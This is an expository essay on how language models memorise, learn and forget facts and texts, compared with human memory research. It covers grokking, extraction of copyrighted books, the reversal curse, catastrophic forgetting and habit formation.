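A model's capacity does not by itself determine whether it memorises before it generalises. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, a long delay between memorising and generalising, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) summarises an explanation, proposed by Varma and colleagues in 2023, of why a network may first fit its training examples by storing them and later switch to computing the answers. Networks learn to store the examples sooner, but computing the answers works with smaller weights. Many training programs include weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero and so favours computing over time.

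To find out which models would show the delay, Song and Ye trained small networks to divide modulo a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The networks trained on half of all possible problems and were tested on the other half.

Networks with well over the capacity needed to memorise their training set still generalised at once, without grokking. With p = 113 there are 6,328 training problems, and storing an arbitrary answer to each takes just under 7 bits, or about 43,000 bits in total. Song and Ye's networks could hold about 0.785 bits per weight, so some 55,000 weights should be enough. This capacity per weight is less than a quarter of the figure Morris and colleagues found, which suggests that capacity depends a good deal on the network and the task.

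Speed was a better guide. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data networks of each size needed to generalise, and how many they needed to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising time fell more steeply with size. Small networks generalised before they could have memorised. Consistent delays began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

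Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes were almost perfectly correlated, but the delay first appeared in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently show a delay. Song and Ye still found a few networks that did, for primes up to 191, but none for the three larger primes they tried.

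These are tiny networks trained on one family of problems, and the results for deeper networks were inconclusive, so it would be rash to infer from them how a commercial model behaves. They do show that a network can generalise without memorising first. They also complicate the account of double descent. A shortage of space may push a model towards general patterns, but some networks with plenty of space still find the pattern first.

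### Why some passages survive word for word

Models can memorise some texts more than others, even when the average is only 0.002 bits per token. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which the amount of training text that models could reproduce rose consistently with model size and with the number of times a text appeared in the data.

In one of the models that Morris and colleagues trained on web text without duplicates, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. The text was mostly English, but 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained stretches of other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A likely reason is that general patterns of English don't help the model predict such a passage, so training can lower the loss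 on it only by storing it. People also remember an odd item in a list better than its neighbours, which psychologists call the von Restorff effect.

To show that a model has stored a passage, researchers usually have to extract it, meaning they get the model to produce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the accepted minimum length at 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Length matters because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. A model that gave every token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 in order only about once in 200 attempts, and no model assigns probabilities that high throughout ordinary prose it has not stored.

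Shorter matches can easily be mistaken for memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares passages a model was trained on with similar passages it had not seen. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B, an open model, reproduced unseen stretches of ten tokens about 24% as often as stretches from its training data, so roughly a quarter of its apparent memorisation at that length was prediction. The same comparison also reveals memorised text that nobody could extract. For some passages from books, the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, would produce the exact words was around 10⁻²⁷, which is still too high for a passage the model had not stored. Ebbinghaus's savings in relearning similarly revealed memory of lists he could no longer recite.

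### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 50 tokens from a book, calculated how likely the model was to continue with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. By this measure, most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

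Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised perhaps 0.6% of passages on average across the collection the books came from, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, effectively all of Orwell's *1984*, and about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. It also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. As a check, the researchers ran the measurement on books published after the Llama models' training had ended, and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

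A model with little room per token can still hold a whole novel, because one novel takes up very little of its total capacity. If a model needs three extra bits to specify each token exactly, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion weights can hold.

Popularity seems to determine which books models memorise, presumably because extracts from well-known books appear widely online. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely copied quotations. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama where a copyrighted book quoted them.

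But repetition and size do not fully explain how much a model memorises. DeepSeek and Qwen models about as large as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, respectively. Newer Llama models had generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to training choices, such as whether the developers removed duplicates.

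Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them from reproducing books. In experiments from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still recovered the following shares of the same Harry Potter book, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
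| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The conditions differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results do not show how much of a book the newer ones would reproduce.

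*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* makes a more sweeping claim, which is disputed. It reports that three commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books after further training. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, replies that this figure counts any match of five or more words, pooled over many attempts, and that the prompts may have given away some of the wording. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported share was between 20% and 51% even though no single attempt matched more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of several hundred words, as genuine. The objection to the 85–90% figure seems right, since nobody ran the same measurement on books that the models could not have seen.

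### Wording and gist

People rarely remember text word for word. In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and then asked whether a test sentence exactly matched one they had heard. Immediately after hearing the sentence, they noticed almost any change. After another 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they mostly missed changes in wording, such as a switch from active to passive, but still noticed changes in meaning. Frederic Bartlett found in the 1930s that English readers who retold an unfamiliar folk tale shortened it and replaced strange details with familiar ones.

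The difference in rote memorisation between people and models probably comes from what each has to get right. A listener usually wants to know what the speaker means and can forget the exact words. In pretraining, a model's loss depends on the probability it assigns to the exact next token, with no credit for a good paraphrase.

People know some texts word for word, such as prayers, anthems and song lyrics. They have usually repeated these texts many times, and rhyme and metre rule out most wrong words. Someone who gets stuck halfway through often has to go back and start again from an earlier line. Models also reproduce more of a text when given more of what comes before. When Cooper and colleagues supplied 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50, the share of *Beloved* that counted as extractable from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

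A person's memory of a text weakens over days without practice. A model can lose a passage during training, when later updates overwrite it, but its weights don't change once training stops, so it will reproduce *1984* as well in ten years as it does today.

### Using what was learned by rote

Teachers often complain that pupils who learn by rote can repeat an answer but not use it. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether the same is true of models. They invented facts about fictional people and works, and trained models on pairs of names with a meaningless symbol between them. A model might learn that the symbol links Gene Finley to Cody Ross, with nothing to indicate that Ross is Finley's mother. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on some of the pairs with an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested it with differently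 worded questions.

In one experiment, a model memorised 100 pairs of this kind about authors and then saw 50 of them with a single form of question.

| Passes through the list | Correct with the symbol | Correct with new questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

More thorough memorising thus led to better use of the facts later. After 20 passes, even one pair with one form of question, repeated eight times, was enough for them to score 76% on new questions. The models could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although they had been fine-tuned in English. They did badly on questions about unrelated matters, so they had not simply learned to say the second name whenever they saw the first. All eight models in the study, with 1 to 14 billion weights, improved in this way.

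This is a modest kind of generalisation. The models had already learned in pretraining what a mother or an author is, and learned from fine-tuning only which relation the symbol stood for. A pupil who has memorised two columns of names, and then hears that the second column lists the mothers, can generalise in the same way. Still, it shows that a model can use facts learned by rote in forms other than the one in which it learned them. The grokking experiments of Song and Ye are not evidence for this, because there the stored answers and the general method are competing solutions, and nothing suggests that the network builds one from the other.

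### Whether models only memorise

Large language models memorise some of their training text, but they also generalise beyond it. Their weights have room for only a sliver of that text, and small networks trained from scratch can solve nearly all of the division problems that their developers held back from training. Still, at least one model contains *1984* more or less complete, so some AI companies have been wrong to argue in court that models keep only statistical patterns.

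Some material can only be memorised, though the phrase also implies that memorising is a failure. Nobody can work out a stranger's date of birth or the second verse of an anthem from a general principle. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

It is often reasonable to claim that a model has memorised the answer to a particular question. The answer alone cannot show this, because the digits of 2 to the power of 100 are the same whether the model stored them or worked them out. A better test is to ask for a power that is unlikely to appear in any training text.

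## How a new fact is learned, used and forgotten

A person can often learn a new fact, such as where a stranger was born, after hearing it once. A fact usually has to appear many times in a language model's training text before the model learns it, and later training can remove it.

### From general patterns to particular facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a model learned facts about invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The researchers generated biographies by inserting these details into sentence templates, and trained a model with about 44 million weights on the biographies. They tested it on the same people in wordings it had not seen, so it could not score well by memorising whole sentences.

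The model went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned how common each attribute was. If fifty universities were equally common, it would give each a probability of 2%, whoever the biography was about. In the second phase, its loss stopped falling, at the best level possible for a model with no knowledge of any individual (3.91 for the fifty universities). The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to link particular people to their attributes only in the third phase.

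What happens during the plateau depends on how the network recalls a fact. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to each token's list, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms each list separately.

Earlier research found that recalling a fact typically takes three steps. When a model completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of", attention in the first layer combines the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then work like a lookup table, adding the attributes associated with that name. Finally, attention in the later layers selects the birthplace and carries it to the position where the model predicts the next token.

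Until that last step works, training can hardly improve the lookup table. When the model predicts the wrong city, the correction is spread over many irrelevant words instead of going mainly to the name. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the plateau is the time the attention patterns take to form. To test this, they imposed the attention patterns of a fully trained model on a new one as it trained, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns copied from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attends to words like "native of" and only a little to the name.

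The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, since a model can form the patterns from a few names that appear often. But the uneven data then slowed learning about everyone else. Starting with a small group and adding the rest later gave the best results. Zucchet and colleagues compare this to infancy, when a child repeatedly sees the same few faces, though they tested only networks.

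### Small gains that fade

These biographies were artificial, and the model was trained on nothing else. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied how a model trained on more ordinary text learns single facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, in versions with 1 and 7 billion weights, and added passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. After every update, they measured the probability that the model gave to the key words.

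Each time the model was trained on a passage, this probability rose almost at once, then fell as training continued on other text. When the model was trained on the same fact ten times, 100 updates apart, the gains built up faster than they faded. Chang and colleagues concluded that models acquire facts by accumulating small gains, each of which they partly lose before the next.

Forgetting between encounters would explain why models do badly on rare facts. As a simplified example, suppose each encounter with a fact adds one unit to the model's memory of it, and half of the total fades before the next encounter. The total then peaks at 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If the encounters are further apart and nine tenths fades between them, the peaks never get much above 1.1, however many encounters there are. In OLMo, the decay followed a power law, somewhat like the shape of Ebbinghaus's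 forgetting curve.

Repeating an identical passage produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 updates the two methods were about level. When trained on paraphrases, the model did nearly as well on new wordings of a sentence as on the original. It gained least on questions that required combining several sentences.

The larger model gained more from each encounter with a new fact than the smaller one. But a model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had read 170 billion. People who know a subject well, by contrast, usually pick up new facts about it more easily. When Zucchet and colleagues regularly changed the set of people a model was trained on, however, it learned facts about new people more easily as training went on. Prior training may therefore help mainly when the new facts have the same form as the old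 ones.

### What frequency explains

Chang and colleagues had to invent their facts because nobody could easily trace a real one through a training corpus. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) have since made such tracing possible for English Wikipedia. They marked mentions of more than seven million people, places and other entities, including nicknames and pronouns. They then trained models with up to 1 billion weights on the text and saved copies of the models at regular intervals.

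Researchers have often used views of a subject's Wikipedia page to predict whether a model will know a fact about it. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer is a better predictor. This is expected from next-token prediction, because a passage about France that leaves out Paris doesn't make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is".

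Yet frequency did not fully determine what the model learned. Between copies saved 20,000 updates apart, the largest model learned 8% of the facts that came up in only one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those that came up in more than a thousand. The wording of the passages may be part of the reason. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model answered correctly had more often appeared in passages that named both the subject and the answer, with "Donald Trump" rather than "he", for example. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether rewording the passages changed the result.

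Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, controlled the text surrounding each fact. They trained a tiny model on 100 artificial facts and ten kinds of background text. The more kinds of background a fact appeared in, the longer the model took to learn it. But in some versions of the experiment, the model never learned to recall a fact in a new kind of background if the fact had appeared in very few, no matter how long it trained. When training time was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best.

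It is less clear whether larger models learn rare facts better. Gottesman and colleagues found that increasing the number of weights from 170 million to 1 billion helped with facts that came up in at least 100 passages, but made little difference to rarer ones. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025). They trained networks of four designs on Wikipedia, each in two sizes. The larger version of every design did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, but size gave no consistent advantage on more common facts.

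The two groups used different tests, which may account for some of the disagreement. Christoph and colleagues had the models choose between given answers, while Gottesman and colleagues had them produce the answer. A model with a weak trace of a fact may be able to choose the right answer but not produce it, just as people can often recognise a name they couldn't recall.

Well-learned facts are also harder to override in a prompt. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by the beginning of the same sentence. Early in training, the model usually completed the sentence with the false answer. Later it did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had frequently appeared together in the training data.

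### People and models learning the same ranking

All of this concerns whether a model can recall a fact. People can also use a fact to draw conclusions they did not have in mind when they learned it. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and models the same facts and compared them on this ability.

The facts came from an invented ranking of five American historical figures by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy, from best to worst. Learners never saw the whole ranking. They judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", as true or false. Each of the four neighbouring pairs had a "better" and a "worse" statement, with the names always in the same order, which made eight statements in all. The human participants went through these 20 times,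 found out after each answer whether it was right, and did arithmetic problems in between.

Learners were tested on 40 statements, without feedback. Eight came from the learning stage, and another eight reversed the order of the names, as in "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". The remaining 24 compared figures who were not neighbours in the ranking, such as Lincoln and Roosevelt, so the learner had to combine facts. Someone who remembered the original eight and guessed the rest would score 60% on average.

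The researchers recruited 72 people and analysed the 54 who got at least 80% right over the last four rounds of learning. They also tested three open models (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek 67B). They fine-tuned these with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In a separate experiment, they put the statements and their answers in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

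| | Rounds needed to pass 90% on the eight statements | Test score with Einstein ranked above Presley | Test score with Presley ranked above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

With in-context learning, the models passed 90% within two rounds.

The version that ranked Einstein lower was more surprising, since most people would expect him to be the better chess player. The difference between versions was statistically reliable for the fine-tuned models but not for people.

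The fine-tuned models got every original statement right, which people did not quite manage, but were at chance on the reversed ones. For example, a model could correctly judge that Lincoln is better than Einstein and still be at chance on whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln. The models did better on comparisons between figures who were not neighbours in the ranking. If they scored 100% on the original statements and 50% on the reversed ones, their totals imply that they got roughly 80% of these comparisons right in one version and 70% in the other. They were most accurate on the top and bottom of the ranking, perhaps because the two ends are easier to learn.

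Models scored higher on the test with in-context learning than with fine-tuning, but still lower than people. Models using in-context learning did worse with the surprising ranking when one or two figures separated the pair in question, even when they could write a chain of thought first.

After the test, participants wrote down the ranking and reported how much they had thought of it during the test. Thirty-seven of the 54 said they had used it a good deal, although nobody had told them to construct one. The other 17 relied more on separate statements. Those who used a ranking scored about 10 percentage points higher. They also answered all the questions at about the same speed, whereas the others took longer when the names were reversed or when one figure stood between them.

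Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished ranking in a single line. It scored almost perfectly, and its chain of thought stayed roughly the same length across questions. When they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, it did about as well as people who had not used a ranking, and it wrote more for longer inferences. The model could therefore use a ranking but did not construct one from the full list of statements.

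The comparison uses only one task, so its results may not generalise. The people who built rankings may have been more attentive than the others, and they described their methods only afterwards. Excluding people who had not learned the statements also raised the human scores. The figure of 35 rounds depends on LoRA and on settings the researchers chose after a small search.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones trained to reason at length might well write out the ranking unasked if they had all the statements in the prompt. But this would not help with the kind of fine-tuning Han and McClelland used. A person can stop between two statements and think about how they fit together, whereas this kind of training only adjusts the weights to make the right answer to each statement more likely.

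### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described how models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. That wording can mislead, because "a robin is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a robin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition. If training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation, the valid reverse is B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For example, "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was a pupil of Plato. A model shows the reversal curse if it learns the forward fact but cannot predict A from B and the inverse relation.

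The training objective suggests why this happens. A text that says "Plato taught Aristotle" trains the model to give "Aristotle" a high probability after "Plato taught". It does not train the model to give "Plato" a high probability after "Aristotle was a pupil of". In principle one probability can be calculated from the other, using Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

But next-token prediction doesn't make the network do this calculation, and the changes that help it produce "Aristotle" after "Plato" don't necessarily help it produce "Plato" after "Aristotle".

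*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) rejects another explanation for the failure, that models don't understand inverse relations. In its controlled tests, accuracy was nearly the same forwards and backwards when the training text included both orders. The paper also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which don't have to produce text from left to right, are less sensitive to the order.

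Order affects people's recall too. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have long debated how well people recall word pairs in the reverse direction. But people can often answer a question by recalling a sentence and thinking about what it implies.

A model can do something similar if the sentence is in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared learning from the prompt with learning through finetuning, using the same material for both and mainly testing Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of texts, taken from Berglund and colleagues, described fictional celebrities such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of a film that doesn't exist. For the people used in the test, the texts always gave the name before the description. In the test, the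 model was given the description and had to choose from four names.

The model was right nearly every time when all the texts were in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them, which is much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after a description in its training, whoever the question was about. It had learned which names belong at the end of a sentence, and this overrode what it had learned about the individuals.

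Fine-tuning did better when the facts were related. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with made-up words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". On reversed statements about these categories, the fine-tuned model scored above chance, probably because related facts helped. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which leads it to give "eagles are a type of bird" a higher probability by association rather than logical inference. Ordinary knowledge is full of such connections, so tests on isolated facts may exaggerate how often the reversal curse matters in practice.

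In-context learning was still more accurate than fine-tuning on this material, but neither did well on categories about which the training texts gave only one fact, such as the broader category they belonged to.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They put the training texts in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose to about the level of in-context learning on the celebrities, and often went higher on the made-up categories. Han and McClelland's more successful participants did roughly the same thing for themselves when they worked out implications while learning. The method requires extra computation, and someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of conclusion to add.

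### Complementary learning systems

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem. The title refers to rat experiments that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues claim that, unlike the rats, a model in training usually learns only what helps with the current task, not what the same text implies for a different one.

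Their explanation draws on complementary learning systems, a theory that James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. A network that stores all its knowledge in shared connections has to learn slowly, because a large change to fit one experience would disturb what it learned from others. But an animal also needs to remember things that happen only once.

According to the theory, the brain solves this with two systems. The hippocampus, a structure in the inner part of the temporal lobe, records single episodes quickly. It uses a small group of active neurons for each one, so the records of even similar episodes overlap very little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays its episodes so that the neocortex can absorb them a little at a time without losing what it had already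 learned. This fits the case of H.M., who lost much of his hippocampus but kept his general knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus also helps people use what they have learned to answer new questions. The neocortex, like a model's weights, may store knowledge in a form tied to the task in which it was learned. The hippocampus preserves the episode itself, so someone who recalls reading "Plato taught Aristotle" can work out who Aristotle's teacher was when asked. The researchers think models lack this episodic memory.

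To test the idea, the researchers gave models a retrieval system that put relevant training examples back into the prompt, and the models did better on many of the tasks they otherwise failed. But the system was an "oracle", meaning the researchers made sure it found the right examples. The result shows that episodes would help a model that could find them, but it doesn't show that current models can. The models also learned to use the retrieved examples only when their training included texts in which one part helped to predict another.

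The biological evidence is also mixed, since damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it impairs only some forms of latent learning. Models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy, so training can produce some latent learning. Many products already get around the problem by searching documents or the system's own memory files and adding the results to the prompt.

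In *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a system that learns only as language models do cannot plan for the long term, reason symbolically or monitor its own thinking, because these abilities depend on the hippocampus. Park argues that language models learn in a way that resembles habit learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the neostriatum. Both learn gradually from errors, spread what they learn over many connections, and respond automatically to a cue.

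Training changes a model's weights gradually, as Park says, but this does not show that a model has only habits. In complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex also learns slowly, and it holds general knowledge as well as skills. Park also leaves out what a model can do with its prompt. The models that Han and McClelland tested learned eight statements in context within two rounds, faster than the human participants. The prompt is therefore a fast but temporary memory. Researchers need to test directly whether models can plan or monitor themselves, because the way the weights change does not show whether they can.

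### What new learning overwrites

Training a model on new material can destroy what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The hippocampus is thought to prevent this in the brain.

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred updates, the model lost much of its knowledge of the original people while learning almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the forgetting worse. Replay, a method named after a process in the hippocampus, mixes some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data. It helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop in knowledge.

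As soon as the original model learned about individuals, it also began making confident wrong predictions about people it had never met. Fine-tuning on new people had to undo these predictions first. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a small network with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting, so most of the damage seems to occur in the feed-forward lookup table.

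In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to stored information when a model learns a skill. They divided a transformer's weights into three groups. Two are in the attention part, where the query-key weights determine how much each position takes from each earlier one and the value-output weights determine what information it takes. The third group, the MLP weights, makes up the feed-forward part.

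The researchers first trained a model with 25 million weights on breadth-first search and on enough random sequences of tokens to fill its capacity. For the search task, the model reads a description of a network of points and lists the connections in the order the search would follow them. Breadth-first search visits all the nearest points before any further away. The model was right on 93% of new networks. The researchers then taught it depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back, and let only one group of weights change at a time.

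| Weights that changed | Accuracy on the new search | Memorised data kept | Memorised data kept with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 91% | 54% | 80% |
| Value-output | 91% | 19% | 76% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 56% |

The MLP group has nearly four times as many weights as either of the other groups. When Peng and colleagues trained only as many MLP weights as there are query-key weights, accuracy on the new search dropped to around 86%, and the model kept 26% or 39% of the memorised data, depending on the method.

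Changing the value-output weights did the most damage, but the model mainly stores the sequences elsewhere. To find out where, the researchers took a model that had only memorised sequences, reset one group of weights to random values, and retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences. They then tested the other nine tenths, which the model could reproduce only if the information had survived in the other weights. With a light memory load, the model recovered none of it after an MLP reset, about 42% after a query-key reset and 35% after a value-output reset. The sequences were therefore stored mostly in the MLP weights, and the model needed its attention weights to retrieve them. With heavier loads, the model recovered no more than 5% after any reset.

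This also explains the last column of the table. When the value-output weights changed, much of the stored information remained but the model could no longer retrieve it, and a little replay restored access. Ebbinghaus's savings likewise showed that information can remain in memory even when it cannot be recalled.

Learning in the opposite direction did even more damage. After memorising new random sequences, the model could no longer complete any breadth-first search correctly, whichever group of weights had changed. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, it still predicted about half of the next tokens correctly if only the MLP weights had changed, 23% if only the query-key weights had, and almost none if only the value-output weights had.

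Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion weights. They chose a weak model so that it would have plenty left to learn. In one experiment, the new skill was predicting the output of a short program, and the old knowledge was the answers to a set of factual questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Weights that changed | Accuracy on programs | Factual answers kept |
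|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 29.4% | 67.2% |
| Value-output | 29.2% | 33.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% |

Training all the weights together left only 4.6% of the factual answers. Changing the query-key weights again did the least damage, but this time changing the MLP weights did more damage than changing the value-output weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks require some factual knowledge, so training on them acts as a form of replay and keeps the facts accessible. The order of damage matches the small model's results with replay, but they did not test this explanation directly in Qwen.

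In both the small model and Qwen, attention weights were better for learning procedures and MLP weights were better for storing information. Training only the MLP weights let Qwen learn 92% of a set of new facts, compared with 30% for only the value-output weights and 1% for only the query-key weights. Peng and colleagues call this division a double dissociation, by analogy with the results from amnesic and Parkinson's patients.

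The likeness to human memory systems is real but limited. In the small model, the attention weights had an advantage of less than one percentage point in learning the new search, unless the groups of weights were the same size. Removing any one group destroyed both abilities, whereas H.M. could still learn mirror drawing. The random sequences are also closer to Ebbinghaus's nonsense syllables than to facts that a person could compare with other facts and apply. Although the MLP weights hold most of the information, they do not function like a hippocampus, because they learn by the same gradual updates as the rest of the network.

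## Habits, automatic responses and deliberate reasoning

Park's claim that language models learn the way people form habits depends on what counts as a habit. Psychologists use the term for more than a well-practised action, and they have ways to test for a habit.

### How psychologists identify a habit

The main test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat some pellets and then gives it a drug that makes it sick, so it no longer wants them. The rat then goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, because a rat that tasted another pellet could learn afresh that pressing isn't worthwhile. If the rat used to press to get pellets, it should now press less. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats did so after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the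 food.

Human habits also depend on a familiar setting. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. Having to eat with the non-dominant hand also broke the habit.

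Habits form when someone repeats an action in the same setting. Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked volunteers to do something once a day after a regular cue, such as breakfast. The action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, but individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days.

Habits are harder to produce in the laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to make people insensitive to devaluation. A few sessions may be too little practice, or people may think harder about what they are doing when they know someone is testing them.

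### Automatic and controlled processing

Automatic processing is fast, takes little attention and starts whether or not the person wants it to. Controlled processing is slow and takes attention, but a person can redirect it as soon as the goal changes. In 1935 J. Ridley Stroop tested what happens when the two conflict by printing colour names in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue, and asking people to name the ink. Naming the ink of a hundred words took about 110 seconds, compared with 63 for a hundred plain patches of colour. Reading the words aloud took hardly any longer in coloured ink than in black, so reading, the more practised response, interfered with naming the ink but not the reverse.

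In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider showed that only consistent practice makes a response automatic. People searched for target letters among other letters flashed on a screen. When a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, each additional letter slowed the search, even after long practice. When the targets always came from one set and the distractors from another, the number of letters eventually had very little effect. After 2,100 trials of consistent practice, the experimenters swapped the two sets. People did worse than they had as beginners and needed nearly 1,000 more trials to return to their starting level.

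### Which marks a language model meets

The signs of habit and automaticity don't always occur together, even in people, so it makes sense to check them separately. The table describes a model that answers without writing a chain of thought.

| Mark in people | Language model |
|---|---|
| Repetition builds the response | Meets it. Most facts and passages have to appear many times in training. |
| A familiar cue triggers the response | Meets it. Rewording a question can change the answer. |
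| The response persists when its outcome is no longer wanted | No direct equivalent, though altered puzzles come close. |
| Practice makes the response faster | Fails. A token takes the same computation however familiar it is. |
| The response leaves attention free for other tasks | Does not apply. Practice frees none of the computation. |
| The response is hard to suppress | Often meets it. |
| The response can occur without awareness | Does not apply. Nobody has an accepted test of awareness in a model. |

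Outcome devaluation doesn't carry over to a model in use, because the model's weights stay fixed and it receives no reward that could be devalued. The nearest equivalent is to keep a familiar cue but change the task so that the usual response is wrong, much as Shiffrin and Schneider did when they swapped the letters. A model that still gives the usual response is behaving somewhat like the overtrained rat. The comparison is imperfect because the rat has learned that the food is bad, whereas the model may have failed to use the words that changed.

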